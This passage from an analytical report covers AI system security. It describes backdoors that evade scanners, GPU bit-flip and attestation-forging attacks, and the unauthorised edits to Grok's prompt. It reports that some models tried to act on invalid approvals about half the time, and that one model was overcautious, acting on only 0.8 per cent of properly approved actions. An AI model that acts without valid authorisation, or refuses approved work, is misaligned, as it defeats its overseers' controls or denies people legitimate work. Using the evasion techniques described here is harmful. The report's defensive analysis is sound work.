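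They also suggest defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the firm trained correctly, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the training. This also helps only when the bank relies on the firm for computing power alone, and not for expertise. Alternatively, the bank could add random noise to each application before classifying it. This can disrupt the secret change if the bank knows roughly how large the change is and the firm has not prepared for the noise. Training the classifier a little further is less promising, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

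### A backdoor that waits for customisation

Attackers can also hide a backdoor by making it depend on two conditions. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BadBone* with image classifiers that users adapt to their own task. In their setup, the user trains a border of coloured pixels, which software adds to every image, and doesn't change the model's weights. The backdoor works only when an image has both a trained border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square.

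The attacker cannot know which border the user will learn, so he learns one of his own on similar images. He then trains the model to misclassify images that have both his border and the square, while keeping it accurate on clean images. Two rounds of this were enough for the attack to work. In one test on pictures of animals and vehicles, the customised model put 98.66 per cent of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class, compared with 12.44 per cent for a clean model. Without a learned border, the square had no measurable effect.

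Yang and colleagues tested three scanners on six backdoored models. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that pushes images into one class and reports a backdoor if its score exceeds 2. The scores ranged from 1.03 to 1.45, so it flagged none of the six. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and looks for suspicious effects, also flagged none. MNTD uses classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. Nearly all of its 50 classifiers flagged the two BiT models, but only 2 to 40 per cent flagged the other four. Yang and colleagues give no MNTD scores for clean models, so its false alarm rate is unclear.

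The paper attributes the failures to the backdoor staying dormant unless both conditions hold. That cannot be the whole explanation, because these three scanners were run on models that already had the learned border. A user who scanned only after customisation would therefore have had the same problem.

Yang and colleagues also tried three methods for removing the backdoor. Two left it working. The third, CLP, removed it but cut the customised model's accuracy from 77.52 to 52.10 per cent, which they count as a failure. That judgement seems too harsh, because a clean model of the same type reached only 54.10 per cent after customisation. CLP mostly removed extra accuracy that the attacker's training had added.

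The attacker in this study supplies the model, so he can sign it himself. He also needs to know roughly what the customer will use it for. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and then customised the model for animals and vehicles, the model's accuracy fell to 11.5 per cent, which any user would notice. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

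### A backdoor divided between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The attack alters up to three neurons in image classifiers so that a small square in the image produces unusually high values there. The model still classifies the image correctly, but a circuit hidden in the chip monitors those neurons. When the values are high, a second circuit changes the model's final scores so that the attacker's class wins. The attack is coordinated in a strict sense, since neither the model nor the chip malfunctions without the other.

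With the altered chip design, the one-neuron versions misclassified every triggered image, and the three-neuron version misclassified 93 to 100 per cent. Without the chip, at most 0.6 per cent of triggered images were assigned to the attacker's class. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, run on the model alone, detected nothing in any of five trials. TED and IBD-PSC, which use a model's internals to spot individual inputs that carry a trigger, flagged triggered and clean images at almost the same rates, so they did no better than guessing. These results are expected, because the model on its own has no harmful behaviour to find.

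Amgain and colleagues also tested the complete system, with the chip's part active, using two tools that examine only inputs and outputs. Both again did about as well as chance. But they did little better against an ordinary backdoor included for comparison, so the result is better evidence that the tools are weak than that splitting the attack helps hide it.

The hardware evidence is thinner. Estimates from standard design software suggest that the extra circuits would enlarge the chip by at most 0.1 per cent and raise its power use by up to 3.4 per cent for one design and by 0.05 per cent or less for the other two. Amgain and colleagues argue that such small differences would disappear in normal manufacturing variation, but they did not test this on hardware. They also limit the threat to custom chips for small devices, excluding the general-purpose processors found in data centres.

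In one of the researchers' scenarios, the customer trains a clean model and the chip manufacturer alters its weights. The altered weights would not match the customer's signed digest, but the customer may have no way to read them from the finished chip. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, suggests inspecting the manufactured chips and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. He told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that he expects the method to carry over to language models, which his team is now studying.

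### What scanners do find

In the same experiments, Amgain and colleagues also tested an ordinary backdoor placed entirely inside the model. IBD-PSC caught every triggered image in all the tests they ran with it, and TED caught 81 to nearly 100 per cent. But TED also flagged about 6 to 8 per cent of clean images. At that rate, a company with 10,000 honest invoices a month would needlessly review 600 to 800 of them. That much extra review might be acceptable if only large payments were checked, but probably not if every invoice were.

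Attackers can also expose a backdoor by using too much poisoned data. *SilentCall* finds that clean examples keep a backdoor from activating without its trigger. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the backdoor can activate on ordinary inputs, so a tester can catch it without knowing the trigger. An attacker who fine-tunes a model therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor, but no more than there are clean ones. An attacker who plants pages in web-scale data does not have this problem, because clean text vastly outnumbers the poison. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned issued the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts when the trigger was absent.

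Most of the scanner results above come from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes, so Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each class in turn. A language model can produce any text, so a scanner would have to search for the harmful behaviour as well as its trigger.

### What records of the data can add

Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking the data as well as the model. They want developers to filter out poisoned content and keep auditable provenance records, which list the data they used and its sources. They consider both practices underdeveloped.

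Reading a random sample of the data is unlikely to reveal poisoning. Suppose the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest run came from 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them would have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. With provenance records, she could search more selectively, looking for groups of pages that appeared in the same week, came from related websites or repeated the same unusual claim. If she found one poisoned page, the records could lead her to others from the same source, and the developer could retrain without them. Digests let her confirm that she is examining exactly the data used to train the model.

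However, a record that a page came from a particular website does not show that its author was honest, and a careful group would use unrelated sites and publish over many months. Records are more useful when the developer knows who contributed the data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate. If no contractor may supply more than 20 examples, a backdoor that needs 50 poisoned examples requires at least three contractors to collude, and one that needs 750 requires at least 38.

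Such a cap works like an approval threshold and has the same weakness if one person can register as several contractors. The developer also has to choose the cap without knowing how many examples a backdoor would need, although for some models a mathematical proof can establish an upper bound on the damage from a given number of poisoned examples.

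## Hardware attestation and tampering while a model runs

A signature check on a model file ends when the software loads the weights. After that, an attacker can change the weights in memory, or the program that uses them, without touching the signed file. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that during loading, the main processor (CPU) usually hashes the weights and then sends them to the graphics processor (GPU), which runs the model. Someone with access to the GPU's memory could alter the weights after they are hashed. A company that rents machines from a cloud provider also cannot see what those machines are running.

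### How a remote user checks a running machine

Attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software it is running. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the firm that runs the chip from the firm that secures it, so a customer can use a cloud provider's machine without letting the provider see the computation.

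Nvidia calls its version confidential computing. Red Hat (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as supporting it, with the Rubin generation to follow. ACM Queue describes the process on the H100, a Hopper chip. As the GPU starts, circuits built into the chip check its firmware and record the firmware's digest, called a measurement. The GPU then opens a secure connection to its driver, which runs in a protected area of the CPU, and encrypts data passing between the two processors. Finally, it produces a signed report of the measurements.

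A common way to measure several pieces of software is to keep a running digest. Before starting each piece, the machine computes

M′ = H(M ‖ H(piece)),

where H is the hash function, M is the running digest so far and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Changing any piece, or the order in which they start, changes the final value.

The company that runs the invoice assistant also needs a report from the CPU, because the software around the model runs there. Intel offers a service that collects evidence from both processors, checks the CPU's report itself and forwards the GPU's to Nvidia's service. The company then compares the measurements with the published values for the approved software. If that software loads only weights with the correct digest, a matching report is also indirect evidence that the correct weights were loaded.

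The company still has to trust the chip makers' designs, which are hard for outsiders to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The measurements also record the software's state at startup, so they do not reveal a weight that changes an hour later.

### Flipping bits in graphics memory

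Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can therefore change data that the operating system doesn't allow them to modify. Researchers had studied this for years in CPU memory before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

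The researchers used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and were able to flip eight bits across the four memory banks they tested. The same method produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

The attack assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the model. They first find a vulnerable bit in their own memory, then release that memory so that the victim's model is loaded into it.

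One bit can do great damage because of how computers store weights. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m, and its size is normally

2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

For a weight of about 0.05, e is 10, or 01010 in binary. Changing the first 0 to a 1 makes e 26 and multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 3,277. One number that large can dominate everything else the model computes.

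Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five image classifiers. Two of them hit the first bit of the exponent, and either one cut the classifiers' average accuracy from 71.26 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but with one of the two harmful flips, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99 per cent of a model's accuracy.

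A company would soon notice an invoice assistant this badly broken, so the experiment is better evidence for sabotage than for undetected theft. But subtler changes may be possible. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips to insert backdoors into models.

### What error-correcting memory catches

The A6000 has optional error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to repair a single flipped bit. This would have stopped GPUHammer, but the researchers assumed it was off, which is the default. They measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 per cent on machine-learning tasks with it on, and it also takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory. They considered this a reasonable trade-off.

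A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the protection was weaker than it had seemed. Its attack hammered the important rows much harder. With error correction off, it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the first attack.

With so many flips, some land close together. For each 16 bytes of data, the check bits can correct one flip and detect two. Three flips can make the data look like a different valid value with one flip, so the memory "corrects" it to that wrong value without raising an alarm. Across four types of card, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips.

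The researchers then turned error correction on. The A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset the card. The researchers estimate that a cloud machine under this attack would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. This attack on liveness exploits the card's safe response to errors it cannot correct.

With error correction on, they also took control of the whole computer. After about four days of searching for suitable bits, an ordinary program needed less than two minutes to access memory it should not have been able to reach. One version of the attack used a triple flip that the memory miscorrected. Another used a detected double flip, which could work because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error. The second version works only if the computer has turned off a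 common protection that limits which memory its devices can reach.

An administrator might notice the attack from a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after counting a few thousand. The attacker can also read the counter and use it to find vulnerable bits.

Nvidia had recommended error correction as the main defence. After Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor in April 2026, Nvidia asked them to keep the attack secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. GPUThor caused no bit flips on newer GDDR6 cards or on the tested cards that use HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the H100. Nvidia's confidential computing also blocks GPUHammer's way of reaching another customer's model, because it gives each GPU to a single customer.

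### Checking the weights again while the model runs

An operator could also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals and compare the result with the approved digest. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose doing this on the GPU itself, which avoids copying the weights back to the CPU. The GPU hashes the model in blocks, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. If one of a million blocks changes, only about 20 of the digests above it change, so after a legitimate update the GPU can recompute those instead of hashing the whole model again.

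Spoczynski and Melara claim that their method takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That is hard to believe as a general figure, since it means hashing more than 1,000 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed at which they say a GPU can read its memory. It also isn't a measure of how much repeated checks would slow the model's answers. Each check has to read the weights, which takes a tenth of a second for 100 gigabytes at 1,000 gigabytes a second. A check every 30 seconds, an interval they use in an example, would therefore occupy the memory for at least 0.3 per cent of the time. Error-correcting memory has a higher measured overhead, but it checks data every time the GPU reads it, whereas periodic hashing would miss a change that somebody made and reversed between two checks.

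More seriously, an attacker who controls the machine can also alter the checking program and make it report success. Spoczynski and Melara want the hardware to attest to the checking program as well, but they list this as a future capability that depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending the CPU's protected area to the GPU. Their design also assumes that attackers cannot break the attestation system.

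### Stealing the key that signs the reports

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company announced an attack on that system. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the data passing between them. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but this team built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, but protected execution is supposed to be safe even then.

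The processor encrypts what it sends to memory, so the device records only scrambled data. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same. An observer who learns what certain values look like once encrypted can recognise them later. The researchers watched the processor create a signature and worked out the secret key from the values the processor looked up. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, whereas the server chips have to protect up to a terabyte.

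On Intel servers, the team recovered the key that certifies a machine's attestation reports, even though the machine was fully up to date and Intel's system rated it as trusted. The researchers could then use the key to sign reports for unprotected software running on any computer. These reports pass the check by the company's software because their signatures match a key certified by Intel.

The attack worked differently on AMD's and Nvidia's products. On AMD's latest servers, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside the protected area. They got past Nvidia's check without stealing a key from its GPUs. Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that an Nvidia report is not tied to the virtual machine meant to use the GPU, so the researchers could present a genuine report from somebody else's GPU along with a forged one for the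 CPU. Using this method, they got a language model chat application to pass Nvidia's check while it ran unprotected.

Forging the CPU report defeats both the CPU and GPU checks here, because the forged report also hides the fact that the GPU report came from another machine.

### An insider and an outsider together

Suppose a thief writes a version of the invoice assistant's software that replaces the bank details on large payments. If he loads it onto the cloud provider's machine, its measurement doesn't match the published value, and the company refuses to send its invoices there. But suppose a technician at the data centre helps him. She attaches the device once, extracts the key and removes the device. They then run the altered software without protection and use the key to sign a report containing the approved version's measurement. The company's check passes, and will keep passing as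 long as Intel and the company trust the key.

The technician provides access to the hardware, and the thief provides the software. Reviewers of the published software would find nothing wrong, because neither the technician nor the thief has changed it.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from machines in known secure locations or from a list of approved CPUs. Several blockchain services have been adopting these measures, which would stop a stranger who runs the attack at home. They offer less protection against the technician, because the key she steals belongs to an approved CPU in a known location. To stop her, the data centre has to control who can open its servers, for example by requiring two people to be present.

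### How the chip makers responded

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its product is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's statement that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. In an earlier notice about similar attacks, Intel advised customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and said that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope, and says that AMD plans no fix.

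Nvidia told Goodin that physical security, together with controls such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its GPUs. But the attack defeats Intel's controls, so most of the protection has to come from physical security. Goodin also found that Nvidia had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", which a customer could easily take to include the technician.

Physical locks do not help if an attacker can steal the chip's secret using software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack, which may not require physical access, on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processor. The researchers first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on its security processor. They then used weak access controls to read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

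## Approval rules and the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

Someone who can edit a chatbot's system prompt can change its behaviour without touching the signed weights or the chip that runs them. This happened at least twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. Both times, xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without permission.

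### The changes of February and May 2025

In February, X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see the line because xAI let users read the prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had played no part and that "the system is working as it should".

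That reading is generous, because if his account is right, one employee could change a live product's instructions without anyone else's approval, and the only check was that people outside the company might notice afterwards.

In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions such replies to questions about a streaming service's name, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. CNBC got similar replies when it tested Grok.

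According to an xAI explanation reprinted by VentureBeat, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

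### What outsiders could confirm

Users read the February instruction themselves, and journalists reproduced the May replies, but the only account of who made the changes and why comes from xAI. According to VentureBeat, the company gave no names and no technical detail about what the May change contained or how it got past review. Grok also generated replies to users stating that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but these are not independent evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible story about its own company without any information about what happened there.

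The extent of the May change is uncertain. Grok also questioned the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused this, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI blamed the change.

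The missing detail matters because different failures of review need different remedies. An employee might have edited the live system directly, an administrator might have switched the review off, or an intruder might have used a stolen account. A colleague might also have approved the change without reading it, although "circumvented" would be an odd word for that. Requiring a second approval does little to prevent direct edits unless the live system rejects text without it, and it doesn't make reviewers read what they approve.

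### Whether xAI kept its promises

The first test came within two months, when xAI updated some of the code behind the bot late on 7 July. Grok was soon praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly brought old instructions back into use. They stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, a poor result for a company that had promised constant monitoring. xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised, and a reviewer could have approved it in good faith, because the problem came from code that fed instructions to Grok and not from an edit to the prompt.

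One of the lines xAI blamed told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this text did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so the public had no chance to review it before it caused harm. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he adds that xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommends a system that updates it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

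xAI did not abandon publication at that point. The same month, Grok 4 turned out to be searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison links to the published fix, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead. In October 2025 xAI still listed the collection of prompts on its GitHub page. But by the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, showed that the last update was six months old. Unless xAI left Grok's instructions alone for half a year, which seems unlikely, the public copy was out of date. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, had warned in May 2025 that publication might be "transparency theater" and end quickly if it embarrassed Musk. The gap in updates fits her worry but does not show why it happened.

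xAI promised stricter review but did not specify the new checks, so outsiders cannot tell whether one employee can still change the prompt alone. Even a perfectly maintained public copy of the prompt would not prove that Grok was running it. To prove this, xAI would need something like the hardware attestation described earlier, with the prompt included in what the machine measures.

### Making the servers refuse unapproved text

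A company can enforce review by programming its servers to load a prompt only if it has a valid threshold signature. To produce one, t of the company's n reviewers have to combine their shares of the signing key. If an employee edits the live prompt without their approval, the signature no longer matches and the server keeps running the last approved version.

The reviewers can sign without ever putting the key back together. In the earlier example of secret sharing, five people held shares of the number 7, and the first three held 1, 8 and 6. Suppose that 7 is the signing key and that a signature is simply the key multiplied by the prompt's digest, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. If the digest is 2, the correct signature is 7 × 2 = 14, which leaves 3. Each of the three reviewers multiplies her own share by 2 and sends in the result, which gives 2, 5 and 1. Combining these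 numbers in the same way as the original shares gives

3·2 − 3·5 + 1 = −8,

and adding 11 gives 3, the correct signature. Nobody has revealed a share or seen the key. This toy version is insecure, because anyone could divide the signature by the digest and recover the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that no known method can reverse in a practical amount of time.

The signature should also cover a version number, as with model files, or an insider could reinstall an old prompt that the reviewers have since withdrawn. The Grok files on GitHub are templates, which software fills in when the bot runs. Parts of the finished prompt may change with each conversation, so the company cannot ask reviewers to sign every one, but it can ask them to sign the template together with the code that fills it in. Under such a rule, reviewers would at least have received July's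 faulty update.

An administrator who can replace the server's checking program, or the public key it uses, can still bypass the approval rules, so changes to either need as many approvals as changes to the prompt.

### What the 2026 experiments tested

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built an approval system for AI agents that have stopped and need a person's permission to continue. Each approver has their own key rather than a share of one key, and the program counts valid signatures from different people on the same record. Separate signatures take up more space than a single joint signature, but they show who approved what.

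Fernandez tested seven scenarios with three approvers, running each 1,000 times. The program accepted every record with enough genuine signatures. It rejected every record that had too few, combined one genuine signature with one forgery, or was signed twice by the same person. These results suggest that the code works as intended, but they provide little evidence about security in practice. The program follows fixed rules, so repeating one scenario 1,000 times is closer to a software test than to 1,000 independent attacks.

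Fernandez ran a more informative test by submitting one valid approval 1,000 times within the five minutes that the program treated it as fresh. The program accepted all 1,000 submissions when it kept no record of used approvals, but only the first when it kept one. A company that counts signatures correctly can therefore still let an insider reuse a colleague's approval if it doesn't record which approvals have been used.

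Fernandez also gave the program a wrong public key for one approver, and it rejected all 1,000 of her genuine signatures. He presents this as a model of an attacker swapping keys, but a real attacker would substitute his own public key and sign with the matching private key, and the program would accept his signature as hers. The design deals with this by requiring a signed approval for any change to the list of approvers. It does not try to stop a thief from signing with an approver's stolen key, or an approver from signing a malicious decision, but it does record whose key signed.

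In these tests a program decided whether an approval was good enough. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model sits between the approval and the action. In one example, an agent handles a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an attacker needs two compromised approvers to produce a valid approval. The researchers asked whether this requirement also restrains the model.

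Some AI models often try to act on invalid approvals. Zhu and colleagues showed four models invalid approvals in 48 simulated tasks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super requested the action anyway in 52.1 per cent of trials and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The payment tool, or its equivalent in each task, checked the approvals independently and carried out none of these requests. Zhu and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, since the tool refuses any request without a valid approval. A company that let the model judge approvals would get very different protection depending on which model it used. Even a careful model sees only a description of a signature, which it cannot verify by reading.

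*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) reports the same pattern with robots. The researchers planted false instructions, such as a notice with a new delivery address, in material that the planning models read. The models followed them in 109 of 240 trials, and a separate program that compared each action with a signed mission blocked all 109. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary and warn that a signature does not show that the mission itself is safe or correctly written.

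Zhu and colleagues also demonstrated this limit. When they gave Llama a false claim with enough compromised signatures, it always requested the action and the tool always carried it out. With one signature too few, neither happened. They tested only one model on 80 artificial tasks, and chose that model partly because it had behaved as expected in a pilot. Still, the tool would respond the same way to requests from any model, because it cannot check whether a properly approved claim is true.

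### Two of three approvers and one shared screen

Suppose a company requires two of three reviewers to approve each prompt change, and that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of compromising any one of them. If these chances are independent, the probability that he gets at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 per cent. With a single reviewer it would be 5 per cent, so the rule cuts the risk to about a seventh.

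Now suppose that all three reviewers read proposed changes on the same internal website, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that the attacker controls it. He can then show them a harmless edit while they sign a harmful one. The rule fails if he controls the website, or if he does not but has compromised two reviewers anyway:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 0.0271.

The risk rises to about 2.7 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the website. Requiring all three signatures barely helps, because the same screen deceives all three people. The last column of the table shows how much each rule reduces liveness if each reviewer is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, again independently of the others.

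| Rule | Attacker succeeds, no shared screen | Attacker succeeds, shared screen | Good change blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 27.1% |

The company could instead keep the 2-of-3 rule and give each reviewer a separate way to view the change. If this cut the chance of deceiving them all to 0.2 per cent, the total risk would fall to about 0.9 per cent. That would reduce the risk much more than requiring a third signature, without blocking any more good changes.

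In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though several authorised people had to sign each transfer from the wallet they emptied. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, altered the website of Safe, the wallet software that the signers used. The site displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved a transaction that handed over control of the wallet, so the signatures were genuine. Cryptocurrency firms had good reason to adopt rules like this one. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that whoever holds the key controls the money and nobody can reverse a completed transfer. Requiring several signatures protected Bybit against the theft of one key, but it did not help when the signers all relied on the same falsified website.

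A system prompt is easier to review than the transaction Bybit's signers approved, because it is written in ordinary language. To avoid signing something other than what the screen shows, each of the three reviewers could fetch the proposed file onto her own computer, compute its digest with separate software and sign only that digest. This helps less if a single compromised company-managed update could reach all three computers.

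The shared cause can also be organisational. If one manager can order two reviewers to sign, the company in practice has a single approver, however many keys it issues. Collusion also makes the calculation too optimistic, because someone planning a fraud chooses a partner who is likely to agree. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of known people, which rules out Sybil attacks.

### Delay, refusals and emergencies

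Under a 3-of-3 rule, one refusal or absence blocks a change, which explains the 27.1 per cent in the table. The 2-of-3 rule handles both attackers and absences better than a single reviewer does, but only if the company has three people available who understand the change. Each of them also has to stop other work to read it, and reviewers who receive dozens of small edits a day may start to sign without reading.

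Models can add to the delay. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Claude went ahead with only 0.8 per cent of legitimate actions under a 2-of-3 rule. The researchers call this a possible drawback of the rule, although it may reflect one model's caution with artificial tasks.

Emergencies are the strongest argument against a high threshold. xAI reversed the February change as soon as users complained, and having to wake two reviewers first would have left it running longer. A company can avoid this delay by setting different thresholds for different actions. Any one engineer on duty could switch the bot off or restore the previous approved prompt, while new text would need two signatures. A malicious engineer could then take the bot offline for a while but could not give it new instructions alone. The company should allow engineers to restore only recent versions, because old prompts can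 be harmful too.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it requires approval from more than one person for access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 included two-party authorisation for access to weights. These rules make it harder for one insider to steal or alter a model, but they would not have covered the changes to Grok's prompt.

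## Majority votes among language models

A company might pay an invoice only if most of the language models checking it classify it as genuine. In the earlier example, three models that each misclassified 10 per cent of invoices produced a wrong majority only 2.8 per cent of the time, provided their errors were independent.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption about software, that separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 programmers the same specification, and each wrote a program without seeing the others' work. The programs were individually reliable, but across a million test inputs, several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

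### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other, Stanford's Helm, covering 71. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent expected by chance.

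Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would choose them too. But whatever the cause, if enough models make the same mistake, the majority vote will pick the wrong answer.

Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were of similar size. These effects were modest. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. A company that buys the best model from each of three developers may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expected. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong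 answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work. The researchers found that a model grading less accurate models overrated them, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions. Gemini alone was right on 90.5 per cent, and three other models also beat the vote.

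The 15 models were right about 75 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote did much better than a typical model. The researchers' conclusion that majority voting "does not help" is therefore too strong. A company that doesn't know which model is best at judging its invoices could still gain from a vote. But the models' shared errors removed most of the possible benefit. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

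Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, and they infer that the group "knows" the answers. That does not follow, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Flaws in the test caused some of the shared failures. Among the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document the models never received, one depended on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data, and one contained an error. But the vote was wrong on about 48 questions, so these four explain only a small share of its errors.

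### The effective number of voters

A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation reduces the value of a vote. Suppose that each of N voters has an error with variance v, and that the errors of any two voters have correlation r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they always err together. The variance of the share of voters who err has one part from the individual voters and another from the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of voters:

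[Nv + N(N − 1)rv] / N² = v[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

For M independent voters, the variance would be v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With 15 voters and a correlation r of 0.5, M is 15/8, or about 1.9. Adding voters barely helps, because M can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

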